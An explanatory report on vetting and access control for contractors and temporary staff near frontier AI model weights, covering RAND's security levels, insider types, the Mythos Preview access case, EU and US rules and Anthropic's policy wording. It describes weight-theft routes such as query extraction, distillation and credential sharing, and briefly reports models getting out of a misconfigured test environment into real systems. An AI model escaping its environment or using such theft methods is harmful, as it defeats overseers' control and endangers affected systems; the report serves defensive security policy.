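# Vetting and access control for contractors and temporary staff who handle frontier model weights

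## Model weights, outside workers and the kinds of access they have

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence depend on many people they do not employ. Staffing agencies send them engineers, cloud firms run the data centers that house their computers, and hardware makers send technicians to repair the machines. Vendors provide people to label data and test models before release, and academics visit for a few months. Vetting and access control are the two ways a company decides how far to trust these people. Vetting means checking who a person is, what they have done and whom they might answer to. Access control means deciding which systems and data they can reach, and for how long.

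Banks, defence contractors and nuclear plants were vetting outside workers and controlling their access long before AI companies existed. AI developers, the companies that train and hold the models, have the same problem with an unusual asset, since the most valuable thing they own is a file.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, consists of a design, called its architecture, and a very long list of numbers, called its weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights using a huge body of text until the model's outputs are good. Anyone who has the finished weights, knows the architecture and can pay for the computing can run the model.

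In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND explained that it focused on protecting the weights because they are the product of all the expensive parts of development, including data, algorithmic improvements and computing. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated several thousand years of work by a single graphics processor. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids the training costs and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

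Unlike the owner of stolen equipment, a developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and may not notice the theft. The thief can make unlimited copies. The developer cannot monitor what people ask a stolen copy, close abusive accounts or shut that copy down, because those controls run on its own servers. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. The press reports it cited concern a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

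Frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, take up terabytes of storage, which slows theft and makes it easier for monitoring systems to detect. RAND warned against relying too heavily on size, though. A copy compressed to four bits per weight still performs decently, and for some common designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to retain dangerous capabilities.

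### Queries, weights and the machines in between

Most people who use a frontier model have query access. They send text and get text back, while the weights stay on servers they cannot access directly.

Weight access is the ability to read, copy or change a model's weights. The category is rather unclear in practice because researchers seldom open the weights file directly. They run code on a machine that holds the file, so their access depends on what they could make that code do. RAND gives the example of a harmless-looking tool that returns a single weight each time it is run, and so returns all of them if it is run enough times. Many popular tools for debugging models, or for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model), give their users full access to the weights without anyone having decided that they should have it.

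Other people control a system that holds weights but don't work with the model, such as an administrator who manages the storage or an engineer who maintains the software that controls access. RAND groups them with direct users because it defines a "sensitive interaction" as direct access to the weights, access to code that can reach them, or access to any code or settings that affect the system's security. This seems right, since someone with that control can usually grant themselves access to the weights. For vetting, it therefore counts as weight access, even if the job description doesn't mention a model.

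Limiting someone to queries also doesn't fully protect a model. Researchers have recovered one layer of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. An attacker can also build a working imitation of a model by training a new one on its answers, a technique known as distillation. Some of RAND's experts thought extracting a full set of weights through queries would be very easy, while others thought it obviously infeasible.

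Outside workers' access to weights depends heavily on where a developer keeps its copies. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights that the research organisation FAR.AI put online, the speaker said weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to scale this back. Where weights are stored this way, an agency worker in the same office can be physically close to them without having formal permission to access them.

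Outside workers can also leave with things other than weights. In July 2026 RAND extended its framework to what it calls algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) lists 44 ways to steal them and proposes five security levels to match. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, so they can't be locked in one place as a file of weights might be. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to pass one on, so a contractor with no access to the weights could still learn them.

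### Who the outside workers are

Developers publish little about which outside workers can reach what. Matching jobs to access is mostly a matter of asking what the work requires.

Three groups can usually do their work with query access alone. Data labellers write and grade the examples from which a model learns. Evaluation vendors are firms that a developer pays to test its models. Outside evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the research group METR, test them more or less independently. But a tester's query access is often more sensitive than a customer's, because the model may be unreleased and the developer may have switched off its safeguards so that the tester can see what it can do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes three incidents of this kind in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had deliberately let the models run without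 their cyber safeguards, a third party's test environment had a configuration error, and the models got onto the internet and into real computer systems, although no one at the third party had or needed access to the weights.

Cloud staff, data-centre staff and hardware technicians work beside the machines but don't need to query the model. RAND includes cleaners and maintenance crews in this group, because an attacker can use any service that enters a room containing a sensitive device. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer cost $180 at the time. Attackers posing as overnight janitors once installed keystroke loggers at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. According to press reports that RAND cites, the people behind Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, set up several front companies to get one mechanic with a USB stick into the plant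 at Natanz.

Agency engineers and visiting researchers are the hardest to assign an access level, because their needs depend on the work they do. An engineer on contract to speed up training may need the same permissions as an employee doing that job, while one who builds the company's billing pages needs none of them. A visiting researcher who studies how a model behaves can work by querying it, but one who studies its internals may need the weights themselves. RAND expected some interpretability research to keep requiring the weights even under its strictest regime.

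Some outside workers never come on site. RAND mentions consultants who configure servers, firms that manage a client's cloud spending and security companies that respond to a client's alerts. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ got into Okta, which handles logins for other companies, through one of Okta's vendors, and then used Okta to reach 366 more companies.

### What makes someone an insider

An insider is a person who can do harm through access they were authorised to have. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI models that act as insiders, collects US government definitions and reduces them to two elements. The person has authorised access to something important, and does something that causes damage. The person need not intend the damage (the official wording is "wittingly or unwittingly") or be an employee. Two of the paper's examples,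 Edward Snowden and Harold Martin, reached classified US material as contractors. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also treats special understanding of an organisation as a form of access. Under that definition, someone who knows how a company names its servers has a little access, which an administrator cannot revoke.

Malicious insiders act on a grievance, for money or from conviction. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to careless insiders who mean no harm. In 2023 AI researchers at Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and internal messages, because an access token they had issued gave access to more than they intended.

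Some people do harm because someone else has recruited or coerced them. According to RAND, recruiters can hide their identity by posing as a firm that pays people to try a new product or, with an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast, as an ally in slowing it down. RAND also describes a common route to coercion, in which the recruiter asks for a small favour, such as copying one file, then explains how serious that was and threatens to report it. These people can be hard to distinguish from malicious insiders. Cuba, for example, recruited the American intelligence analyst Ana Montes by appealing to views she already held.

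An impostor is somebody who should never have had access. A state may train someone for years before they apply for a job. Probably more often, an outsider uses a real worker's identity. The attackers who took tens of millions of background-check records from the US government's personnel office got in with a credential they had stolen from a subcontractor.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A background check has some chance of catching a planted candidate, but it is unlikely to identify a technician who will make a mistake when tired. It cannot help when someone else logs in with an honest contractor's password.

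### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND built its framework from the literature and from interviews with 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six people who worked on information security for governments, and only two specialists in insider threats. RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to armed seizure of the building.

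Several of the vectors apply directly to outside workers, including vendors with access to information and various forms of unauthorised physical access. RAND also lists bribes, extortion and the planting of candidates under human intelligence, along with what it calls organisational leverage, where for example an investor promotes a collaboration that gives a partner institution legitimate access. A visiting researcher could get formally approved access this way.

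RAND then sorted attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and asked its experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector would be for each grade against an average technology company with only basic security. If a vector scored above 1 for a grade, RAND included the defences against it in the matching security level. Each of the five levels, SL1 to SL5, includes all the measures from the levels before it.

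| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Insiders this takes in |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | None, beyond basic training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Careless staff, through training and drills; deliberate insiders are out of scope |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Disgruntled workers, people bribed or threatened by criminals or competitors, outsiders using a worker's login |
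| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Workers whom such groups recruit, coerce or plant |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same, with a major state's full effort behind them |

RAND discusses insiders mainly at SL2 and SL3. The level at which a bribed or planted worker belongs depends on who is running them, and the last column follows that rule. RAND says that the SL2 threat model leaves out insiders and that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a developer that claims SL2 is claiming very little about its contractors.

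RAND's rules for outside workers at the higher security levels are strict but slightly puzzling. At SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, and at SL4, third parties may never have access to the weights or the protected setup around them. Yet SL3 also requires any supplier whose staff could access sensitive material, including weights, to be as secure as the developer, which seems to assume that some suppliers could have that access. RAND also wrote its personnel measures, including screening, for "employees". It does not say whether an agency engineer who has worked in the building for a year is an employee, who would need screening, or a third party, who could not have access to the weights.

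RAND offered the levels as a rough calibration, not a standard. Its experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the rest, and they differed more over human and physical attacks than over ordinary hacking. They largely agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. The levels grade systems but not the people who work on them, and the SL5 Task Force, a group working towards the top level, has since tried to fill that gap with sensitivity levels for staff.

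### The Mythos Preview case

The best-known incident so far involving an outside worker at an AI developer concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme under which it would give the model only to a limited set of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, so that they could repair their own systems first.

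A handful of other people gained access the same day. Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, on 21 April, in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), relying on one unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents its reporters had seen. The users belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord. One member worked for a third-party contractor, as Fortune (2026) also reported. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* adds that this person had permission to use Anthropic's models and software for evaluation work.

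Even with that permission, the group had to work out where Mythos was online. It guessed the location from the format Anthropic had used for other models, with the help of data from a breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used, and Lapsus$ exploited that to get into Mercor. The thieves allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Much of it concerned job candidates, but Mercor also handles data for AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company afterwards.

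After gaining access, the group continued to use Mythos regularly. Accounts of how the access was shared differ slightly. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the contractor's credentials, while Tom's Hardware reports that the worker found a way in and then opened the model to "colleagues", which may be a loose word for the Discord group. The members seem to have asked Mythos for harmless things such as simple websites. The group attributed this to curiosity about new models, while Tom's Hardware reports that they did it because dull requests were less likely to draw Anthropic's attention, and these explanations could both be true.

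Anthropic confirmed on 22 April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendor environments, the separate systems in which a supplier's staff work with its models. It told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it had so far detected no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems. The company said this within a day or so of the story, so it is limited evidence that no wider breach occurred.

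The group used the model without authorisation but did not steal its weights, and none of these accounts describes anyone copying them. The group sent requests to a model running on machines it did not control, so whoever controlled those machines could end the access by changing a permission or moving the model to another address. Neither measure would have stopped the group from using a stolen copy.

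The worker also doesn't fit neatly into the usual types of insider. Nobody reports a bribe or a threat, and the worker's access was genuine. The worker acted deliberately but, if the group's account is true, didn't want to do damage. A check for debts, convictions or foreign ties might well have found nothing.

RAND's framework does not fully cover the misuse of contractors' logins. RAND asks developers to review their vendors' security from SL2 upwards, but it studied only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not the misuse of legitimate interfaces. A developer could protect its weights to a high standard and still have a contractor's login shared in a group chat. Labellers, testers and most other outside workers never have any access beyond a login of this kind.

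## What laws and company policies require of developers

The closest thing to a legal rule on vetting contractors who can access a frontier model's weights is one clause in an appendix to a voluntary European code. American laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish how they protect their weights, and let them decide whether to include background checks. Developers' own policies are more detailed in places, but developers can rewrite them. Their wording can also be unclear. In 2025, Anthropic and one of its critics disagreed about whether "insider", an important term in Anthropic's policy, covered people outside the company.

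### The European clause

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, and heavier ones on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool, released on 10 July 2025, that may still shape what people expect of developers elsewhere. Companies that don't follow the Code must still meet their duties under the Act, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show compliance by other appropriate methods. It gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the rules, for instance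 by demanding information or recalling a model.

The last of the Code's three chapters mentions personnel. According to the European Commission, this chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies, but warned that the Act's threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the last chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

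Section 4.4 of Appendix 4 to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers insider threats, calls for background checks on any employee or contractor who can read or change unreleased model parameters (the chapter's term for weights), or who "might reasonably obtain" that ability. The checks also cover people with the same access to the systems that control who can reach the weights. They therefore apply to an administrator who never touches a model but could grant someone else permission to copy it, and to an agency engineer who has no access today but might reasonably get some next month.

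The clause does not cover labellers and evaluation vendors who only send queries. The contractor in the Mythos Preview case apparently had only query access, so the clause would probably not have required a check on that person. It is debatable whether a technician employed by a cloud company counts as a developer's "contractor". A separate measure covers the technician's physical access. It restricts data centre entry to required personnel and calls for regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices.

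The clause does not specify what a background check must examine or what result should disqualify someone. Its stated aim is to guard against insider threats "attempting to gain work-related access", which suggests that the drafters were mainly thinking of people who seek a job in order to gain access. For people who pass the check honestly but later take a bribe, the chapter includes training on how to recognise and report insider threats, periodic "personnel integrity testing", and limits on access. Developers are to authorise each person and each piece of software that needs access to the weights, review those authorisations at least every six months, and limit how many people can reach the weights through interfaces that lack extra protection.

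Even a company that has signed can leave out the background checks. If it departs from a listed measure, for example because of how it is organised, it must put in place an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules. However, a developer would have some trouble explaining what else protects it from a planted contractor. The security duties lapse once a developer releases the weights for download, and they never apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

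The chapter usually requires developers to bring in independent evaluators and give them adequate access, which may include a model's internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement applies "without prejudice to" the background-check clause, which seems to mean that evaluators who need to read unreleased weights must still undergo the check. Evaluators also need appropriate information-security arrangements of their own, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

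### State laws that require publication

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties".

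The law's closest term for insiders is "internal parties." An agency worker with a company login is either an internal or an external party, so the framework must address the risk either way. But the law doesn't require the developer to vet that worker. A developer could describe encryption, access logs and a limit on data leaving its network without mentioning who it lets in. If it states in its framework that it screens every contractor with access to weights, it must comply with that statement. This gives outsiders something to enforce, but also gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the statement vague.

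SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their removal, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a contractor copied a frontier model onto a drive and sold it, the theft would not meet this part of the definition unless someone was injured or killed. The Mythos Preview case would not meet it either, since it involved queries rather than weights.

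SB 53's definition of "deploy" affects outside workers more directly. A developer does not deploy a model when it makes the model available to a third party primarily to develop or evaluate it, so duties that begin with deployment do not apply when a developer hands an unfinished model to a testing firm or a contract engineer. This reasonably avoids treating every test as a product launch, but it also means the public may learn nothing about a stage when outside workers can have unusually sensitive access.

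New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the legislature first passed it, New York reworked the act largely on California's model, with published frameworks and incident reports rather than staffing rules. The sponsors of the main federal bill list the RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws it would displace. They want the federal government to take over transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting from the states. A state law requiring background checks at AI developers would fall outside those three areas.

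### Federal bills and the defence act

By 2 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had prepared a discussion draft of a much broader federal law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) used much of California's structure. Large developers would publish a framework that included their cybersecurity for "nonpublic model weights", but the draft omitted California's phrase about internal or external parties. Developers could redact the framework to protect trade secrets or security. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

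The draft was stricter than SB 53 about stolen weights. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would be a critical safety incident, even if it injured no one, and the developer would have 15 days to report it. The definition also covered any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which is broad enough that a lawyer might try to apply it to shared logins.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft sets no duty to screen contractors in its framework rules, but it would regulate the independent verification organisations that audit developers' compliance and judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these firms, set their qualifications and write rules on conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore need a licence to examine a developer's security, while the draft would require no vetting of an engineer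 from a staffing agency who maintains it. The table of contents also lists a section on certifying and auditing "temporary fellows", but it falls under research security, separate from the developers' duties. Another section concerns a report on the security of model weights and data centres.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan, with four co-sponsors, introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. Congress has not yet passed it, so it is not binding. The bill would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the draft. As in the draft, they would have to report unauthorised access to weights even without proof of harm. The bill also adds a public register in which larger developers would have to disclose their ultimate owners. Its main provisions do not require a similar disclosure about who works for them, or include a rule on vetting.

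The sponsors also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers, a change that may matter more to outside workers than to employees. The bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, so a data-centre technician who noticed that a developer had left its weights exposed could tell the government. But the technician's employer, which may depend on the developer for business, could still dismiss the technician for reporting it, unless another law prevented this.

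Two other federal measures address the subject as a matter of national security. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, introduced in the House in June 2025, would have the National Security Agency write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft, which could recommend vetting but not require it. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it procures, and lists insider threats among the risks to address. This looks more likely to produce an actual duty to vet staff, because the Pentagon can make its requirements a condition of its contracts, though they would bind only developers that sell to it. Export controls can also affect which foreign workers may see controlled technology, but they depend on nationality and destination and are not a general test of trustworthiness.

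The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 adds little on contractor vetting. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed it as a voluntary agreement. The Associated Press and other outlets described its main terms as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and reported no personnel rule. A company could choose to count contractor screening as an internal control.

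### What developers have promised

Anthropic has published the most detailed plans for personnel security, though it labelled them non-binding. In October 2024 it listed the security controls it meant to have in place for models at its third safety level (ASL-3) and noted that many were already working. It planned several clearance levels, with permissions specific to each role, and a structured insider-threat programme. It also planned to remove persistent high-privilege access to weights. Anyone who needed the weights would have to use a hardware key, give a reason and get an employee's approval, and would then receive temporary access with the smallest workable set of permissions. Researchers would have tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait, to set off an alarm if anyone went looking for them.

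These controls would limit contractors as much as employees if Anthropic applied them to both. The plans leave this unclear, since the part about clearance levels refers only to "employee access". Anthropic did plan to vet outside partners that needed a model with altered safeguards, as a safety tester might. It would first assess the partner's overall trustworthiness and whether the intended use was beneficial. Anthropic called this vetting a "compensating control" because it would make up for the missing safeguard. But the partner would usually be an organisation, and even a trustworthy organisation can employ someone who shares a login on Discord.

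The other large developers' published commitments focus on attackers, security levels and the number of people with access. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities to recommended security levels based on RAND's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for stronger security controls once a model reaches the company's "High" capability level. Meta promised in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 to limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 aims for security that can stop a motivated thief without state backing.

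Developers revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may change. For outside workers, Meta's approach has an advantage over the others because it starts with who gets access. Its weakness is that a "core research team" might or might not include a contract engineer or a visiting academic, and Meta decides.

### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first released in September 2023, was "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Its ASL-3 Security Standard committed Anthropic to being "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights. The policy covered attackers including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

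Until 14 May 2025, the standard also excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", who are probably few. That day, in version 2.2, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, and described the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic's policy defines it by access, not skill. A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to such systems or "can request time-limited access". A skilled hacker in the sales department with no such access would therefore be a basic insider, while an engineer of ordinary ability who could request an hour of access would be a sophisticated one. Anthropic promised "robust controls" against basic insiders and placed sophisticated insiders outside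 the standard.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promises to withstand corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their clouds, so copies of its weights must run in many of their data centres. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team could alter access logs or redirect traffic to a machine it controlled. He thought a competent team with unlimited physical access to a machine could extract the weights from its memory. Anthropic had published a paper on measures that would make this harder, which he took as a sign that most data centres did not yet use them.

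Habryka thought such a theft unlikely, putting the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent. Max Hodak, who argued with him on Twitter, thought even this far too high, since the executives would be committing a felony against a customer and might go to prison. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had risked as much over emissions tests, for a smaller gain. His complaint rested mainly on Anthropic's promise to protect against a class of attacker, in which he saw no exception for attackers who were unlikely to try.

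The argument fails if cloud staff count as insiders, because the exclusion would then cover cloud staff with access to the machines. Habryka thought this stretched the word "insiders" to an extreme, since he took it to mean employees "or at most contractors" of Anthropic. He pointed out that the policy's list of attackers uses the phrase "internal employees". He also posted a chatbot's reading of the document, which placed vendors under "supply chain" and staff under "workforce". The chatbot's agreement is weak evidence, but the two headings support him. He added that, under the broad reading, Anthropic could send its unencrypted weights to the head of a rival company and still keep its promise.

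Anthropic's answers were hard to reconcile. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all the environments where its models run, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. By Habryka's account, Clinton later wrote to him that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. A second person replying for Anthropic, apparently the "Holden" Habryka mentions, also said the policy did not cover the scenario. He cited the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defines insiders by their authorised access rather than their employer. He thought people with such access had enough in common to form a natural category, whoever employed them.

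Later in the exchange, though, he narrowed this considerably. He had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean somebody with *authorised* access to the weights, and after asking around he still didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems that process them. On this reading, Anthropic did promise to withstand attacks by a cloud partner's staff who could touch the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that it could, although he had not seen all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka replied that his original complaint then applied again, since most data-centre managers presumably had no authorised access to the weights either.

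The definitions give very different counts of sophisticated insiders. Habryka estimated that the broad one covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, where he had expected 50 to 100. His opponent doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. Another participant defended the cloud providers, writing that Amazon's Nitro System gives no Amazon employee any means of reading customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps in it. Habryka was not persuaded that this would hold against someone with unlimited access to the hardware. Neither side could settle the point in public, partly because Clinton would not discuss particular partners.

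Habryka seems to have had the stronger argument about the wording. A reader who saw "internal employees" in the list of attackers would not guess that "insider", a few lines later, might include people at Google. The broader usage is normal in security work, but a company that adopts it in a public promise needs to tell its readers.

The dispute hardly matters for Anthropic's own contractors, since even Habryka was willing to count them as insiders. An agency engineer who could request time on a system that processes weights would be a sophisticated insider on either reading, and so outside the ASL-3 standard. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop disgruntled workers and people bribed by criminals. Version 2.2 therefore gave the public no assurance about the outside workers with the most dangerous kind of access. This does not show that Anthropic left such contractors unchecked, and its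 2024 plans suggest that it did not.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version with version 3.0 of the policy, which it now called a "voluntary framework". The contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) centers on safety roadmaps and risk reports, with the old safety levels in an appendix. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026. During the argument with Habryka, the second Anthropic respondent had said he would push for clearer wording in the next revision, but Anthropic's summaries of the changes from 3.0 to 3.3 list no new definition of "insider".

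The table sets out how the main instruments treat outside workers.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Does it cover weights? | Does it name outside workers? | Does it require vetting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary, but one way to meet binding duties | Yes, until release or deletion | Yes, contractors | Background checks, or an alternative with the same effect |
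| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes, through a published framework | Only as "internal or external parties" | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, on California's pattern | No | No |
| Great American AI Act | No, a discussion draft | Yes, through a published framework | Licensed auditors | Licences for auditors, with no screening of contractors in the framework rules |
| FRONTIER Act | No, an introduced bill | Yes, through incident reports | Auditors | No contractor screening among its main provisions |
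| Anthropic's 2024 security plans | No | Yes | Partners who need altered safeguards | Due diligence on those partners |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Voluntary, and since replaced | Yes | Disputed | Controls on basic insiders, with sophisticated insiders excluded |

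## Ranking roles by the harm their access could do

An employer needs to know how much harm a role's access could do before it can decide how thoroughly to vet the person filling it. A large gambling debt is a serious concern if someone can copy a frontier model, but hardly matters if they restock the kitchen. US government agencies therefore rate the job before they investigate the person, a process security staff call position risk designation. An agency assesses how much damage someone could do by misusing a position, assigns the position a level, and uses that level to choose the investigation.

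The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* makes the head of each agency responsible for designating the sensitivity of its positions. The method comes from the Office of Personnel Management, whose *Position Designation System with Glossary* (2017) requires agencies to evaluate every federal position by its duties. A footnote adds that federal investigative standards also apply to contractors' employees. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Position Designation Decision Form* assigns points for factors such as public trust, level of authority and the supervision the job receives. These factors all describe the job rather than the person who holds it. Supervision is probably the most useful of them for an AI developer, since an engineer from a staffing agency who works alone on the storage system at night can do more damage than one who needs a colleague's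 approval for every change.

Rating jobs first also makes it harder for a manager to skip checks on a contractor they like, and it reveals sensitive jobs that everyone had overlooked.

### From assets to tiers

A developer would start by listing the assets it needs to protect. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which proposes adapting government clearances for AI companies' employees and contractors, lists weights, training data, private code, new algorithmic techniques and research relevant to national security. In a forum comment, luiscosio, who works on the SL5 Task Force's sensitivity levels, adds the test sets used to evaluate models, the tools AI agents use and the settings a model runs with.

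For each asset, the developer then lists everyone who can reach it, including anyone who could grant themselves access. Permission lists, door records and supplier contracts are better sources for this list than the organisation chart.

The developer next identifies the worst harm each of these people could do, including harms other than theft. Someone who can't read the weights might still alter them, corrupt the training data, or stop the machines. The developer assigns a tier to match that harm and reviews it when the person's duties change.

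When ranking roles by the worst harm they could do, a sensible rule is to take existing controls into account, but only those that the worker cannot switch off. If no controls counted, almost everybody would be in the top tier, because even a cleaner could plant a device that records keystrokes and captures an administrator's password. An escort lowers the harm a cleaner could do, but an access log does little to limit an administrator who can delete it.

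### The SL5 Standard's five levels

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI developers. It is a non-binding preliminary draft, version 0.1, written for the SL5 Task Force and published in March 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force brings together AI companies, data-centre operators, chip providers and national security figures, and has a working group on personnel. The standard's acknowledgements include the heads or deputy heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

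The draft adds requirements to the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. One is that a developer should give every position a sensitivity level based on the position's access to security-critical systems and to "covered models", which are the models the developer has decided need this protection. The developer should review each level annually and whenever the position's duties or access change significantly.

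| Level | Position | Examples of what applies |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary corporate access | Baseline checks, a standard confidentiality agreement |
| SenL-2 | Defined in a separate document | The same kind of agreement |
| SenL-3 | Defined in a separate document | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Defined in a separate document | Verified interviews, notice of travel |
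| SenL-5 | Custody of weights | Unescorted entry to the most protected areas, restrictions after leaving |

The separate document is *The Sensitivity Levels Framework*, which the Task Force dates to November 2025. It defines all five tiers in detail, sets out the vetting procedures and explains how to treat awkward cases. A developer therefore can't tell from the standard alone where SenL-2 ends and SenL-3 begins. The duty to report foreign contacts suggests that the drafters start to worry about foreign intelligence services at SenL-3.

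The strictest rules apply to the standard's Red Zones, hardened rooms modelled on those US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material. Only people with SenL-5 may enter one unescorted, and even then two authorised people must be present at all times, a rule known as two-person integrity. A SenL-5 holder must continuously escort everyone else, including SenL-4 holders and vendors, and someone must log what they do.

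This creates a problem that the draft doesn't resolve. The entire protected network, including the office terminals researchers would use, sits inside Red Zones. A researcher who worked at one of those terminals every day but never touched the weights would still need either SenL-5 or a permanent escort. Either the top tier would include far more people than "custody of weights" implies, or the custodians would spend much of their time escorting colleagues. Neither outcome would suit the RAND experts who wanted very few people to have authorised access to weights.

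A later wording may narrow the rule. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which appears on an unofficial copy of the standard's website and may not be final, ties vetting to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, the smaller isolated parts of the network that hold the models. It also presents two routes, the sensitivity levels and a formal partnership in which the government investigates people itself. In version 0.1, the drafters had already doubted whether private vetting could stop the most capable states.

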